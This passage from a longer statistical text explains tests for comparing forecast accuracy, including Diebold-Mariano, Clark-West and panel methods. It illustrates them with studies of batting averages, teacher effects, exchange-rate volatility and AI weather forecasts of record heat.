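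In the hiring survey, with the running average as method 1, the four differences are 24, −16, 0 and 0. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 16.5, so the standard error is 8.2 and the statistic is 0.24. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, the survey would have to run for about 65 years before the difference became significant.

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the test in 1995. Diebold (2012) stresses in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* that it needs only the forecast errors, so it works for expert judgments, surveys and forecasts derived from market prices, where there may be no model to examine. The test mainly assumes that the mean, variance and autocorrelations of $d_t$ stay the same over time, which the analyst can check roughly by plotting the series. The analyst can compute the statistic by regressing $d_t$ on a constant, and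 can add an indicator for recessions to see whether the methods' relative accuracy changes over the business cycle.

### Overlapping horizons

Twelve-month forecasts made in January and February have eleven months in common, so a surprise in June affects both errors. The differences $d_t$ then tend to be high or low together, and $n$ of them contain less information than $n$ independent ones. The variance estimate has to include their autocovariances:

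$$\hat V = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j.$$

Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, and $\hat\gamma_j$ is the sum of the products of deviations $j$ periods apart, divided by $n$.

Suppose two-quarter forecasts give the eight differences 3, 5, 1, −2, −1, 2, 4 and 0. Their mean is 1.5, $\hat\gamma_0$ is 5.25 and $\hat\gamma_1$ is 1.28. Ignoring the overlap between forecasts gives a statistic of 1.85, which is significant at the 10 percent level. Allowing for the overlap raises $\hat V$ to 7.81 and lowers the statistic to 1.52, which is no longer significant at that level.

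The effect is much larger at long horizons. If a no-change forecast's error is the sum of twelve independent, normally distributed monthly shocks, its squared errors $j$ months apart have a correlation of $(1-j/12)^2$. If the differences between two methods have the same correlations, $\hat V$ should be about eight times $\hat\gamma_0$. Ten years of monthly outcomes then provide about as much information as 15 independent outcomes, and a statistic of 2.8 before correction should be 1.0 after it.

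In a short series, the sum in the formula can be negative. The widely used Newey-West estimator avoids this by giving less weight to more distant autocovariances. In the two-quarter example, it would halve the weight on $\hat\gamma_1$, giving a statistic of 1.66. One-period forecasts can also have correlated errors if a method repeats the same mistake, so Diebold recommends a standard error that allows for serial correlation in general.

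### True coefficients or estimated ones

The Diebold-Mariano test takes the forecasts as given. In 1996 Kenneth West worked out how such tests behave when the forecasts come from regressions that the analyst estimates and keeps updating. His hypothesis is that the two models have the same expected squared error at their true coefficients. Sampling error in the estimated coefficients can make $\bar d$ more variable, and West's standard error allows for this. For MSPEs from least-squares regressions, this adjustment vanishes in large samples, so his statistic is then much the same as Diebold and Mariano's.

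Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, contrast this with the test of Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White (2006), whose hypothesis concerns the expected error at the *estimated* coefficients. Giacomini and White keep the length of the training window fixed, so the estimation error never disappears, however long the test period, and their test evaluates the method as fitted, including that error.

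One hypothesis can be true while the other is false. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.1$, the two forecasts are equally accurate with a rolling window of about 100 observations, so Giacomini and White's hypothesis is true at that window length, while West's is false at any window length.

Giacomini and White also test a stronger hypothesis, that nothing known at the forecast origin predicts which method will do better. The analyst multiplies each $d_t$ by one or more variables known at the origin, such as the latest outcome, and tests whether the average of each product is zero. This test can detect that one method is better after high outcomes and the other after low ones, even if they are equally accurate overall.

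### When one model contains the other

Many studies compare a small benchmark with a larger model that contains it, such as a random walk with a regression that adds interest rates. If the benchmark is the true model, we should expect the larger model to have the higher MSPE, because it estimates coefficients whose true value is zero and the errors in those estimates add noise to its forecasts.

Each useless coefficient raises the MSPE by a fraction of only about $1/R$, but this penalty can determine which model has the lower MSPE. Clark and West (2004), in *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis*, simulated a larger model with a constant and one slow-moving predictor, both useless. With 120 training observations and 144 outcomes, the benchmark had the lower MSPE in 90.3 percent of the simulations.

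Nesting causes a second problem. If the larger model's extra predictors are useless, the two models make identical forecasts at the true coefficients, so with more and more data both $\bar d$ and its standard error shrink towards zero, and the statistic no longer has a normal distribution. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, ran 48 sets of simulations in which the extra predictors were useless. A one-sided test at the 10 percent level should have rejected the benchmark in 10 percent of the simulations in each set. The median rate across the sets was 0.8 percent, and a test that rejects this rarely also misses predictors that do help.

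Their remedy follows from a little algebra. Let $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ be the forecasts of the small and the large model. Since $e_2 = e_1 - (\hat y_2 - \hat y_1)$,

$$e_1^2 - e_2^2 = 2e_1(\hat y_2-\hat y_1) - (\hat y_2-\hat y_1)^2.$$

If the small model is true, its errors are essentially unpredictable, and the first term on the right averages about zero. The second term can't be positive, and its average is the penalty for estimating useless coefficients. The Clark-West adjustment adds the squared difference between the forecasts back:

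$$f = e_1^2 - e_2^2 + (\hat y_2-\hat y_1)^2 = 2e_1(\hat y_2-\hat y_1).$$

Suppose the small model forecasts 12, the large model 18, and the outcome is 14. The errors are 2 and −4, so the difference in squared errors is 4 − 16 = −12, which favours the small model. Adding back the squared difference between the forecasts, 36, gives $f = 24$, which favours the large model. The large model moved the forecast in the right direction, but three times as far as needed. A positive average of $f$ is evidence that the extra predictors contain information, even if the fitted model gives them too much weight.

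The analyst divides the average of $f$ by its standard error and rejects the small model at the 10 percent level if the result exceeds 1.282, or at the 5 percent level if it exceeds 1.645. The test is one-sided because a useful predictor makes the average positive. The normal distribution is only an approximation here, and Clark and West justify it with simulated critical values instead of a proof. In their 48 sets of one-step simulations, the nominal 10 percent test had a median false-positive rate of 8 percent, and the rate never exceeded 10 percent.

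The approximation is worse for long horizons. For twelve-month forecasts with a rolling window of 120 months and a test period of the same length, a test at the 10 percent level had a false-positive rate of 18.8 percent. Using critical values from a bootstrap lowered this to 11.2 percent. The bootstrap repeats the whole comparison on artificial data without predictability.

### Noise in the forecast and noise in the outcome

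The Clark-West adjustment and the correction for test noise both subtract something from an MSPE. The test-noise correction subtracts the same amount from every method's MSPE, so it cannot change their order, but the Clark-West adjustment can because it applies only to the larger model.

Clark and West's example shows the difference. They forecast quarterly US GDP growth for 1985–2004 with a regression on the previous quarter's growth, then added four lags of an index of economic activity. With a rolling window of 67 quarters, the larger model had a slightly higher MSPE than the smaller one. The adjustment was about 1. For comparison, the table also assumes that the GDP figures contain test noise with a variance of 1.

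| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw MSPE | 3.89 | 3.93 |
| After subtracting the assumed test noise | 2.89 | 2.93 |
| After the Clark-West adjustment | 3.89 | about 2.9 |

The adjusted difference had a $t$-statistic of 2.07, which is strong evidence that the index helps to predict growth. Even so, the larger model's squared errors over those twenty years were slightly larger than those of the model without the index, so the result does not show that the larger model forecast better.

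Estimation noise makes real forecasts worse, so the corrected MSPE keeps it. The Clark-West figure removes this noise, so it doesn't measure how accurate the fitted method is and should not go into a relative MSPE. It also doesn't measure the population gain, which is the gain the larger model would bring at its true coefficients. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$ and 50 training observations, the raw difference in expected squared error is 1.01 − 1.02 = −0.01. The expected squared difference between the forecasts is $\beta^2 + 1/50 = 0.03$, so the adjusted difference is 0.02. This is positive even though the larger model forecasts worse, and it is twice the population gain of 0.01.

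In another example, Clark and West (2004) used interest-rate differences to predict monthly changes in the dollar against four currencies. The no-change benchmark had the lower MSPE for the yen, the pound and the Swiss franc. After the adjustment, the test rejected the benchmark at the 5 percent level for the Canadian dollar and the franc. The franc result therefore does not mean that the interest-rate model forecast better than the benchmark.

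### An alternative for nested models

*A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* (Pitarakis, 2020) keeps the ordinary MSPEs but computes them over different but overlapping sets of outcomes. With 100 outcomes, for instance, the analyst could average the small model's squared errors over the first 90 and the large model's over all 100. The two averages then differ by chance even if the models make identical forecasts, so the standard error no longer shrinks faster than usual as the sample grows.

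If the small model's average covers a fraction $\lambda_1$ of the outcomes and the large model's covers $\lambda_2$, and the squared errors are independent with variance $v$, the difference between the averages has a variance of about

$$\frac{v}{n}\cdot\frac{|\lambda_2-\lambda_1|}{\lambda_1\lambda_2}.$$

If the errors are normally distributed with variance 1, $v$ is 2 and the standard error for the fractions 0.9 and 1 is 0.047. The large model's MSPE would therefore have to be about 8 percent lower for the result to be significant in a one-sided 5 percent test.

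The statistic has a normal distribution in large samples, even if the error variance changes over time or the predictors move very slowly, as dividend-to-price ratios do. Pitarakis's simulations show accurate false-positive rates and good power when the fractions are chosen suitably. The hypothesis is still about the population models, as in the Clark-West test. The analyst also has to choose the fractions, and should do so before seeing the results. A crash in the last ten outcomes counts against the large model alone, and only the standard error allows for that.

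### Testing with noisy outcomes

Noise in the test outcomes cancels out of the expected difference in squared errors but makes each individual difference more variable. *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (Hoga and Dimitriadis, 2021) shows that tests of the Giacomini-White type remain valid with squared errors, so their false-positive rate stays close to the chosen level in large samples. But the noisier the outcomes, the less likely these tests are to detect a real difference.

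The noise must average zero given everything known at the forecast origin. Cole's preliminary GNP figures, which were too low on average, would not have met this condition.

In their simulations, the true level follows

$$y_t = 0.8 + 0.2\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where the shock $\varepsilon_t$ has variance 1. One forecast is the best possible one, $0.8 + 0.2\,y_{t-1}$, plus random noise that has nothing to do with the outcome. The other leaves out the constant and forecasts $0.2\,y_{t-1}$, so it is always 0.8 too low on average. The two are equally accurate when the random noise has a variance of $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Hoga and Dimitriadis moved this variance above and below 0.64 to make one forecast or the other better. They tried samples of 50, 100 and 500 outcomes and six levels of test noise, with 10,000 simulations for each setting.

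The false-positive rate was about 5 percent at every noise level, as intended. Power declined steadily as noise increased, and at the highest noise levels the test detected differences barely more often than it gave false positives. The design is simple enough that the reason can be calculated. The next table gives the variance of $d_t$ when the two forecasts are equally accurate, and the number of outcomes needed for the same standard error as without noise.

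| Test noise variance divided by variance of true level | Variance of $d_t$ | Outcomes needed, relative to no noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 7.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 11.3 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 16.6 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 32.6 | 5.5 |

More accurate outcome data restore the lost power, as Hoga and Dimitriadis show with US GDP growth from 1985 to 2019. They compared professional and Federal Reserve forecasts made one, two and four quarters ahead. The later forecast for a given quarter should be better because the forecaster knew more. In all 12 comparisons, the test gave a lower p-value with the most recent GDP vintage than with the first.

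Using squared error matters for the test's validity because, with absolute errors, noise can create a difference between two forecasts that are equally accurate against the true level. Hoga and Dimitriadis constructed such a pair and added noise with half the variance of the true level. The test then rejected equal accuracy too often, and the problem grew with the sample size. But the spurious difference was only 0.005, and they used samples of 5,000 to 20,000 outcomes to make its effect visible. The loss of power would be a more serious problem in a typical economic study.

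### The case for full-sample tests

Diebold objects to using any of these tests to choose between *models*, because splitting the sample wastes information there too. For two nested linear models with normally distributed errors, the most powerful test is the standard F-test on the full sample.

Hansen and Timmermann make the loss precise. They divide the difference between the two models' total squared errors in the test period by the variance of the regression errors. For one-period forecasts from an expanding window, with a constant error variance and $q$ extra coefficients, they prove that in large samples

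$$\frac{\sum e_{1t}^2-\sum e_{2t}^2}{\hat\sigma^2} \approx W_T - W_R + q\log\frac{R}{T}.$$

$W_T$ is the Wald statistic for the extra coefficients in the full sample, and $W_R$ is the same statistic in the initial training data. With one extra coefficient, the Wald statistic is the square of that coefficient's $t$-statistic. In simulated samples of 200 observations, the correlation between the two sides of the formula ranged from 0.93 to 0.98.

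The last term is negative and equals the expected penalty for estimating useless coefficients. With one extra coefficient and a split halfway through the sample, it is −0.69. The subtraction of $W_R$ is surprising because it discards whatever evidence for a predictor comes from the training data. Suppose a predictor has a $t$-statistic of 3 in the full sample. If its $t$-statistic in the training half was 0.5, the out-of-sample figure is 9 − 0.25 − 0.69 = 8.1. If it was 2.5, the figure falls to 9 − 6.25 − 0.69 = 2.1, even though the full-sample evidence is equally strong. Hansen and Timmermann calculate that splitting at 75 percent of the sample instead of 25 percent reduces power as much as throwing away 42 percent of the data.

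The good replies mostly defend other uses of the procedure. Hansen and Timmermann point out that a forecaster may want to know which fitted method does better, including its estimation error, and she can't learn this from a full-sample test of the coefficients. Diebold himself thinks out-of-sample comparisons are useful for studying particular historical episodes, for example to see whether a model forecast well in recessions but not in expansions. He adds that this requires the data vintages of the time. When the forecasts come from a survey or a panel of experts, there are no coefficients to test.

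They disagree more about data mining. Hansen and Timmermann think that a search over many predictors is less likely to produce spurious findings out of sample than in the fitted data, though out-of-sample tests have less power. Diebold replies that full-sample criteria that penalize extra coefficients can also guard against overfitting, and that splitting the sample lets the analyst search over split points as well.

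For a stable linear regression, the full-sample test is the better way to decide whether a predictor matters. The case for it is weaker when coefficients change, as Stock and Watson's results suggest they often do for inflation and output.

### Many methods at once

An analyst who tests 20 methods that are no better than the benchmark, each at the 5 percent level, has a 64 percent chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, which here requires a p-value below 0.25 percent. This is stricter than necessary when the methods make similar forecasts, because their tests then tend to give the same result.

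Diebold mentions two methods that account for these similarities by resampling the data. White's reality check compares the largest improvement over the benchmark with the largest improvement that chance would produce if no method were better than the benchmark. The model confidence set, by Hansen, Lunde and Nason, needs no benchmark. It removes methods that are significantly worse than the others until the remaining ones do not differ significantly. The remaining set contains the best method with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. When the outcomes are few or noisy, the set may include nearly every method, which reflects the evidence better than a ranking would.

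Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2023), in *Out of Sample Predictability in Predictive Regressions with Many Predictor Candidates*, add each predictor from a large pool separately to a benchmark that contains only a constant. They compute a test statistic for each pair of models and average the statistics. Because the models are nested, they use a device like Pitarakis's to keep the standard error from shrinking toward zero. They split the test period into two unequal blocks and average the benchmark's MSPEs from the two blocks, giving each block equal weight. With blocks of 40 and 60 outcomes, each outcome in the first block has a weight of 1/80 and each in the second has 1/120. The larger model's MSPE weights all 100 outcomes equally.

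If none of the predictors is useful, all the pairwise statistics approach the same value in large samples. Their average then has the same normal distribution as each of them, and the analyst need not estimate how they are correlated. However, averaging can dilute the evidence for one good predictor when there are many useless ones, so Gonzalo and Pitarakis add a modification that increases the test's power. If the test rejects the benchmark, a further step picks out the strongest predictor. In their application to US economic activity, this was new orders in manufacturing.

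### Panels of series

When the same two methods forecast many series, the extra series can make a test more powerful, but usually by less than their number suggests. For example, suppose the differences $d_{it}$ for 100 series have a pairwise correlation of 0.2 in each period. The variance of their average is then 20.8 times what it would be if they were independent, so the 100 series provide about as much information as five independent ones. Treating all 100 as independent would give a standard error less than a quarter of the correct size.

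Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2023), in *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data*, solve this by first averaging the differences over all series in each period:

$$\bar d_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_{it}.$$

They then apply the Diebold-Mariano test to the series $\bar d_t$. The variation in $\bar d_t$ over time already reflects any correlation between the individual series, so the analyst does not have to model that correlation. But the test needs a reasonably large number of periods.

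With few periods but many series, the analyst can instead divide the time span into blocks, average the differences in each, and run an ordinary $t$-test on the block averages. This works with as few as two blocks if the block averages are roughly independent and close to normally distributed. However, to be significant at the 5 percent level, the $t$-statistic must exceed 12.7 with two blocks and 4.3 with three.

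A pooled test measures average accuracy, so it can hide opposite results in different series or years. Qu and colleagues compared the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for 1990–2019 with those of private forecasters surveyed by the firm Consensus Economics. For economic growth, they mostly found no significant difference, except at the height of the financial crisis in 2008, when the IMF's forecasts were more accurate. For inflation in the current year, the IMF was significantly more accurate overall. Most of that advantage came from countries that are not advanced economies, so the overall result would be little help in choosing between inflation forecasts for an advanced economy such as Germany.

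## Published studies that use the procedure

Few published studies carry out every step of the procedure. Brown's study of batting averages comes closest. It splits a season at three dates, compares each method with a simple benchmark and subtracts the test noise. The other studies discussed here skip or change at least one step, which affects how to interpret their main results.

### One baseball season, three split points

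Brown had monthly counts of hits and at-bats for every Major League player in 2005. In his main split, he used results from April to June to forecast those from July to early October. He fitted the methods to the 567 players with at least 11 at-bats in the first half, and scored the forecasts for the 499 of them who also had at least 11 in the second half. He also tried splitting the season after the first month and after the fifth.

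The naive benchmark repeats a player's average from the training months, and the group-average method gives every player the same forecast. The other five methods shrink each player's average towards a common one. In simulations, Brown set the variance of ability among players other than pitchers to 0.0011 on his transformed scale. These players had 158 at-bats on average in the first half, which gives a noise variance of 1/(4 × 158) = 0.0016. For a player with that many at-bats, the standard shrinkage formula gives his own record a weight of 0.0011/(0.0011 + 0.0016) = 0.41. A player who hit .300 (30 percent) in a group that averaged .255 would therefore have a forecast of about .273.

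Two of the five methods use this formula. One estimates the variance of ability by the method of moments, and the other by maximum likelihood. A Bayesian method averages over many possible values of that variance. The James-Stein method shrinks every player's estimate by the same proportion, however often he batted. The nonparametric method does not assume that abilities follow a normal distribution.

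The table gives each method's corrected squared error divided by the naive forecast's. A dash means that Brown gave no figure.

| Method | 1 month, all players | 3 months, all players | 3 months, pitchers | 3 months, others | 5 months, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group average | 0.250 | 0.852 | 0.127 | 0.378 | 0.955 |
| Method of moments | 0.240 | 0.593 | 0.129 | 0.387 | 0.904 |
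| Maximum likelihood | – | 0.902 | 0.117 | 0.398 | – |
| Bayesian | – | 0.884 | 0.128 | 0.391 | – |
| Nonparametric | 0.169 | 0.508 | 0.212 | 0.372 | 0.944 |
| James-Stein | 0.218 | 0.525 | 0.164 | 0.359 | 0.808 |

The naive forecast performed worst in every column. Brown's text describes James-Stein as much worse than the group average for players other than pitchers, but his table shows it with the lowest error, 0.359.

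### Why the ranking changes

Much of the change comes from the benchmark, the naive forecast. Its error in estimating true ability comes from luck in the training at-bats, so three times as many at-bats reduce its squared error by about two thirds. The group average's error comes from real differences between players, which stay the same however long the training period is. Its error relative to the naive forecast's therefore rises with a later split, from 0.378 after three months to 0.955 after five for players other than pitchers, even if its forecasts are just as accurate as before.

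Brown calculated how much data the naive forecast would need to match the accuracy of the group average. For the 435 scored players other than pitchers, the naive forecast's expected total squared error after three months was 1.154, against about 0.380 for the group average. To match it, the naive forecast would need three times as many at-bats, or a season and a half. For pitchers, who bat rarely and differ little in ability, it would need 3.4 seasons.

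Yet the two methods performed almost equally well after only five months, probably because Brown scored a different set of players. For the five-month split, he required more than 25 at-bats in the training months to exclude players who hardly ever bat. A player with 11 at-bats adds 0.023 to the naive forecast's expected total, while one with 26 adds less than 0.010. Excluding these players therefore helped the naive forecast most.

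Mixing pitchers with other players also affects the ranking. In the first half of the season, pitchers hit .153 and the others .255, so a method that recognises two groups has a large advantage when it forecasts everyone together. The nonparametric method does this to some extent, because it shrinks very low averages less strongly towards the overall average. Maximum likelihood gives most weight to players with many at-bats, who tend to be good hitters with similar averages. It therefore underestimated how much ability varies and gave nearly everyone the same forecast.

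Knowing which players were pitchers reduced the error more than any of these refinements. If the analyst forecasts each player with the average of his group, pitchers or non-pitchers, Brown's results for the two groups combine to a ratio of about 0.29 over all players. The best method without that information had a ratio of 0.508.

After Brown separated the groups, most methods had errors too similar to rank reliably. The five-month column is even less certain because its test period lasts little more than a month. Crede, a regular player, had 62 at-bats in that period, which gives a noise variance of 0.0040, nearly four times the variance of ability in the simulations.

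The ranking also depends on how much weight each player gets. When Brown weighted the squared errors by first-half at-bats, the group average became 12 percent worse than the naive forecast. The group average counts all players equally, including many pitchers who seldom bat, so it is too low for the regulars who dominate this measure. An average weighted by at-bats had 0.741 times the naive forecast's error. James-Stein was best on this measure, with a ratio of 0.502, ahead of the nonparametric method's 0.560.

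For all players after three months, noise made up about half of the naive forecast's expected raw error. Without the correction, the nonparametric method's ratio would have been about 0.75 instead of 0.508, and the group average's about 0.93 instead of 0.852.

### Was ability constant?

Brown's correction relies on ability staying constant, and his overall test of the two half-seasons found only a slight departure from that.

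No individual player stood out either. Because he tested hundreds of players, he used a procedure that limits the expected share of false alarms among the players it flags. It flagged nobody at a limit of 5 percent, and flagged its first players only when he raised the limit to nearly 50 percent.

The monthly results for 514 players also fitted the assumption well, with p-values of 0.2 or more for several overall tests. Izturis had the most suspicious record, hitting .333 and .350 in the first two months and .105 in the third. Among so many players, chance alone would produce a record at least this extreme about 5.5 percent of the time.

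Small violations would not matter much. If the true noise variance were 5 percent above the binomial figure, the nonparametric method's ratio for all players would fall from 0.51 to 0.48.

The choice of which players to score is a more serious concern. Of the 567 players, 68 had too few at-bats in the second half to be scored. Managers may bench a player because he is hitting badly, so some of the missing players were probably unlucky in July. The noise in the remaining outcomes would then average slightly above zero, and the usual correction doesn't remove this bias.

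Brown varied the split point and also checked that dividing the season at the All-Star break in mid-July would not noticeably change his main conclusions. But every split uses the same season, so the results cannot show how the methods would rank in other years.

### Using the season before

Brown chose to use only data from 2005, although he expected earlier seasons to improve the forecasts. Neal (2011) replied in *Simply Better*, fitting two linear regressions to players' averages from the two halves of 2004 and using them to forecast the second half of 2005. The regressions beat three of Brown's methods on four measures of error.

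This comparison gave the regressions an extra season of data. Neal therefore repeated it, giving Brown's methods the same amount of data, and the regressions still did better. They also did better at forecasting on-base percentage, which counts walks as well as hits.

One possible explanation is that a regression learns from an earlier season how far to shrink. Brown's methods must estimate this from the spread of first-half averages and a set of assumptions, and the estimate can be badly wrong, as it was with the maximum-likelihood method. The 2004 data came before the test period, so using them involves no leakage. The result does not contradict Brown's comparison, which tested forecasts based on the current season alone. It suggests that finding a better source of data or a simpler model can matter more than choosing among sophisticated shrinkage methods. But the batting-average comparison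 has only one test period, the second half of 2005.

### How the other studies differ

The next table shows how four other studies handled the main steps.

| Study | Training and test data | Benchmark | Subtraction of test noise | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | Batting in 2002–2011, then 2012 | Each player's 2011 average | In two of three measures | Standard errors, other split points |
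| Kwon | Five years of teachers' results, then a sixth | An estimator that treats teachers' effects as constant | In choosing the forecast weights | Other test years |
| Andersen and colleagues | Exchange rates in 1986–96, then 1996–99 | The mean of the test outcomes | Yes | Other split points |
| Wessel and colleagues | Pretrained weather models, tested on 2022 | ECMWF's physics-based forecasts | In a supplementary analysis | Other test years |

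### Three error measures for one set of forecasts

Banerjee and colleagues had up to ten seasons of data for each player, so they could base their forecasts on much more than half a season. They scored the forecasts for the 370 of their 932 players who had results in 2012. Their method, NEST, shrinks both a player's average and the estimated variability of his results. They compared it with each player's long-run average, with a method based on nonparametric maximum likelihood, and with the overall average for 2011.

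The table gives Brown's corrected error, the weighted error not corrected for noise, and the corrected error for ordinary batting averages. The printed formula for this last error subtracts too little noise. All figures are relative to the naive forecast.

| Players and measure | Long-run average | NEST | Maximum likelihood | Overall 2011 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, corrected | 0.352 | 0.350 | 0.463 | 1.958 |
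| All, weighted | 0.676 | 0.670 | 0.668 | 1.495 |
| All, ordinary averages | 0.501 | 0.498 | 0.582 | 1.783 |
| Pitchers, corrected | 0.629 | 0.628 | 0.659 | 0.804 |
| Pitchers, weighted | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.659 | 0.769 |
| Pitchers, ordinary averages | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.124 | 0.337 |
| Others, corrected | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.535 | 0.551 |
| Others, weighted | 0.679 | 0.667 | 0.656 | 0.973 |
| Others, ordinary averages | 0.619 | 0.604 | 0.651 | 0.682 |

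NEST had the lowest corrected error in all three groups, but maximum likelihood did best on the weighted measure for all players together and for non-pitchers, and on the third measure for pitchers.

These disagreements matter less than they may seem to, because many of the gaps are tiny. NEST's advantage over a player's long-run average is 0.002 for all players and 0.015 for non-pitchers. Banerjee and colleagues give no standard errors, but both gaps are well below the chance variation in Brown's simulations. Using several seasons of data is clearly better than using the latest season alone, and even the simplest way of using them gives nearly all of the gain.

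The overall average had almost twice the naive forecast's corrected error here, but did slightly better than the naive forecast in Brown's study. The naive forecast here uses a whole season instead of half of one, so luck affects it less. Using one average for pitchers and everyone else is therefore worse by comparison.

The pitchers' ratios are far lower on the third measure than on the first, which is odd because subtracting too little noise should pull a ratio towards 1. There were only 45 pitchers, so a few large misses by the naive forecast may explain it. On the ordinary scale, the naive forecast would have a very large error for a pitcher who happened to hit .400 in a handful of at-bats. Brown's transformation gives such a pitcher less relative weight because it stretches differences between low averages.

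### A 35 percent improvement for teachers

Teachers' effects on their pupils can change from year to year, so a forecaster may want to give recent results more weight. Kwon's method estimates such weights from the data. With five years of results, it finds the weights on years 1 to 4 that best forecast year 5, then applies them to years 2 to 5 to forecast year 6. This assumes that the relation between successive years stays the same. Kwon applied the method to 1,185 New York City teachers and found an MSE 35 percent lower than the conventional estimator's.

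Kwon reports the 35 percent in his introduction without saying whether he subtracted the noise variance from the errors for year 6, as he does when choosing the weights, and this matters for interpreting that figure. He probably did, because he defines the target as the error against the teacher's true effect.

| Noise share of the conventional estimator's raw MSPE | Corrected improvement if 35% is the raw figure | Raw improvement if 35% is the corrected figure |
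|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 28% |
| 40% | 58% | 21% |
| 60% | 88% | 14% |

If the 35 percent figure comes from raw errors, the method improves estimates of teachers' true effects by more than 35 percent. If it comes from corrected errors, the improvement in predicting next year's measured results is smaller than 35 percent.

Another of Kwon's findings avoids this problem. He considered dismissing the 5 percent of teachers with the lowest estimates, about 59 people. Switching from the conventional estimator to his forecasts changed 58 percent of the names on the list. In the out-of-sample year, the average teacher effect was about 20 percent lower for the new list than for the old list. This comparison doesn't require subtracting the noise, because noise with mean zero does not bias an average if it is unrelated to the noise in the years used to make the list. The average of 59 noisy results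 is still uncertain, though.

The study also seems to cover only teachers who taught in all six years, since multiplying 1,185 teachers by six years and about 24.5 pupils per class gives almost exactly the 174,239 pupil records in the data. The improvement could differ for new teachers or those about to leave, whose results may change faster.

### How much the correction raised volatility forecasts

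Andersen and colleagues report that their correction raised measured predictability by up to forty percent. That figure comes from the fitted data for the mark/dollar rate, and the increases out of sample were smaller. The table gives the $R^2$ before and after correction for forecasts one day ahead over the 596 trading days from December 1996 to June 1999. It has separate columns for forecasts of the variance, its square root (the standard deviation) and the logarithm of the standard deviation.

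| Exchange rate | Variance | Standard deviation | Log standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark/dollar | 0.158 → 0.200 | 0.246 → 0.296 | 0.285 → 0.350 |
| Yen/dollar | 0.197 → 0.230 | 0.338 → 0.366 | 0.373 → 0.419 |
| Yen/mark | 0.189 → 0.215 | 0.344 → 0.378 | 0.424 → 0.483 |

The correction raised the out-of-sample $R^2$ by 8 to 27 percent. Changing the scale had a much larger effect. For the yen/mark rate, the raw $R^2$ more than doubled between the first column and the last. A few extremely volatile days dominate the variance, and the logarithm reduces their influence. On one day in October 1998, the yen made what Andersen and colleagues call a "once-in-a-generation" move, and leaving out that day and the days around it gave somewhat higher values of $R^2$.

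They estimated the noise separately for the fitted and test periods instead of pooling them. With 48 half-hourly returns a day, the test period alone has enough data to estimate its noise.

The main limitation is that this $R^2$, like one of Pollok's measures, comes from regressing the outcomes on the forecasts, so it ignores any errors that rescaling could remove. The corrected $R^2$ of 0.200 for the mark/dollar rate is the share of the variation in true volatility that the forecasts could explain after ideal rescaling. Without rescaling, the forecasts would have explained at most that share.

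### Record heat in two reconstructions

Wessel and colleagues examined whether the noise correction changed their conclusion. Their main comparison doesn't correct for noise and uses ECMWF's operational analysis as the outcome. Three days ahead, the AI models WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen had Brier scores for record heat 24 and 21 percent lower than ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. A statistical adjustment of the physics-based forecasts, similar to those weather services use, lowered their score by 14 percent. The AI models also missed fewer records entirely. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39 to 45 percent of records were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts, compared with 9 to 21 percent for the two AI models' sets of forecasts.

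The exception was the most extreme events three days ahead in the other reconstruction, ERA5, where the physics-based model did better. Much of the difference between the two datasets arose in mountains, where the operational analysis has a resolution of 9 km and ERA5 has a resolution of 31 km. The AI models had learned the finer pattern from the operational analysis, so they often gave a high probability to records that do not appear in ERA5. By contrast, an earlier model trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the physics-based model on ERA5 in 2020 but did worst of all on the operational analysis.

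After the correction, the AI models had better scores on both datasets, so the main conclusion did not change and the exception no longer applied.

This support is weaker than it appears, because the corrected score is probably inaccurate at the highest thresholds. When forecasts are scored against the operational analysis and ERA5 is assumed to be the truth, the corrected score estimates the ordinary score against ERA5. That ordinary score is available, and the physics-based model does better on it at the highest thresholds, whereas the AI models do better on the corrected score.

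A likely cause is that ten ranges of forecast probability are too few, especially with all locations pooled. Records made up less than 1 percent of cases, so most forecasts must have fallen in the lowest range, from 0 to 10 percent, which groups a forecast of 0.1 percent with one of 9 percent. Wessel and colleagues also warn that at the most extreme thresholds, the score is only a diagnostic, since the two datasets disagree so often there that the formula divides by a number close to zero. The extended score is no longer proper, so a forecaster might improve her expected score by stating a probability she does not believe.

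The weather station records are better evidence. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 lowered the Brier score for these records by 10 percent and WeatherGen by 7 percent. Twelve hours later, when it is daytime over most of the world's land, the reductions were 19 and 16 percent. The AI models therefore do lead at the stations, but at three days their lead is less than half as large as in the main comparison.

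The comparison has a strong benchmark and careful significance tests that account for the relationship between weather on nearby days. The difference from the unadjusted physics-based forecasts was significant for all 420 combinations of model, score, threshold and forecast length. However, the tests cover only 2022. Heatwaves would occur in different places in another year, and Wessel and colleagues note that individual events strongly influence the regional results.
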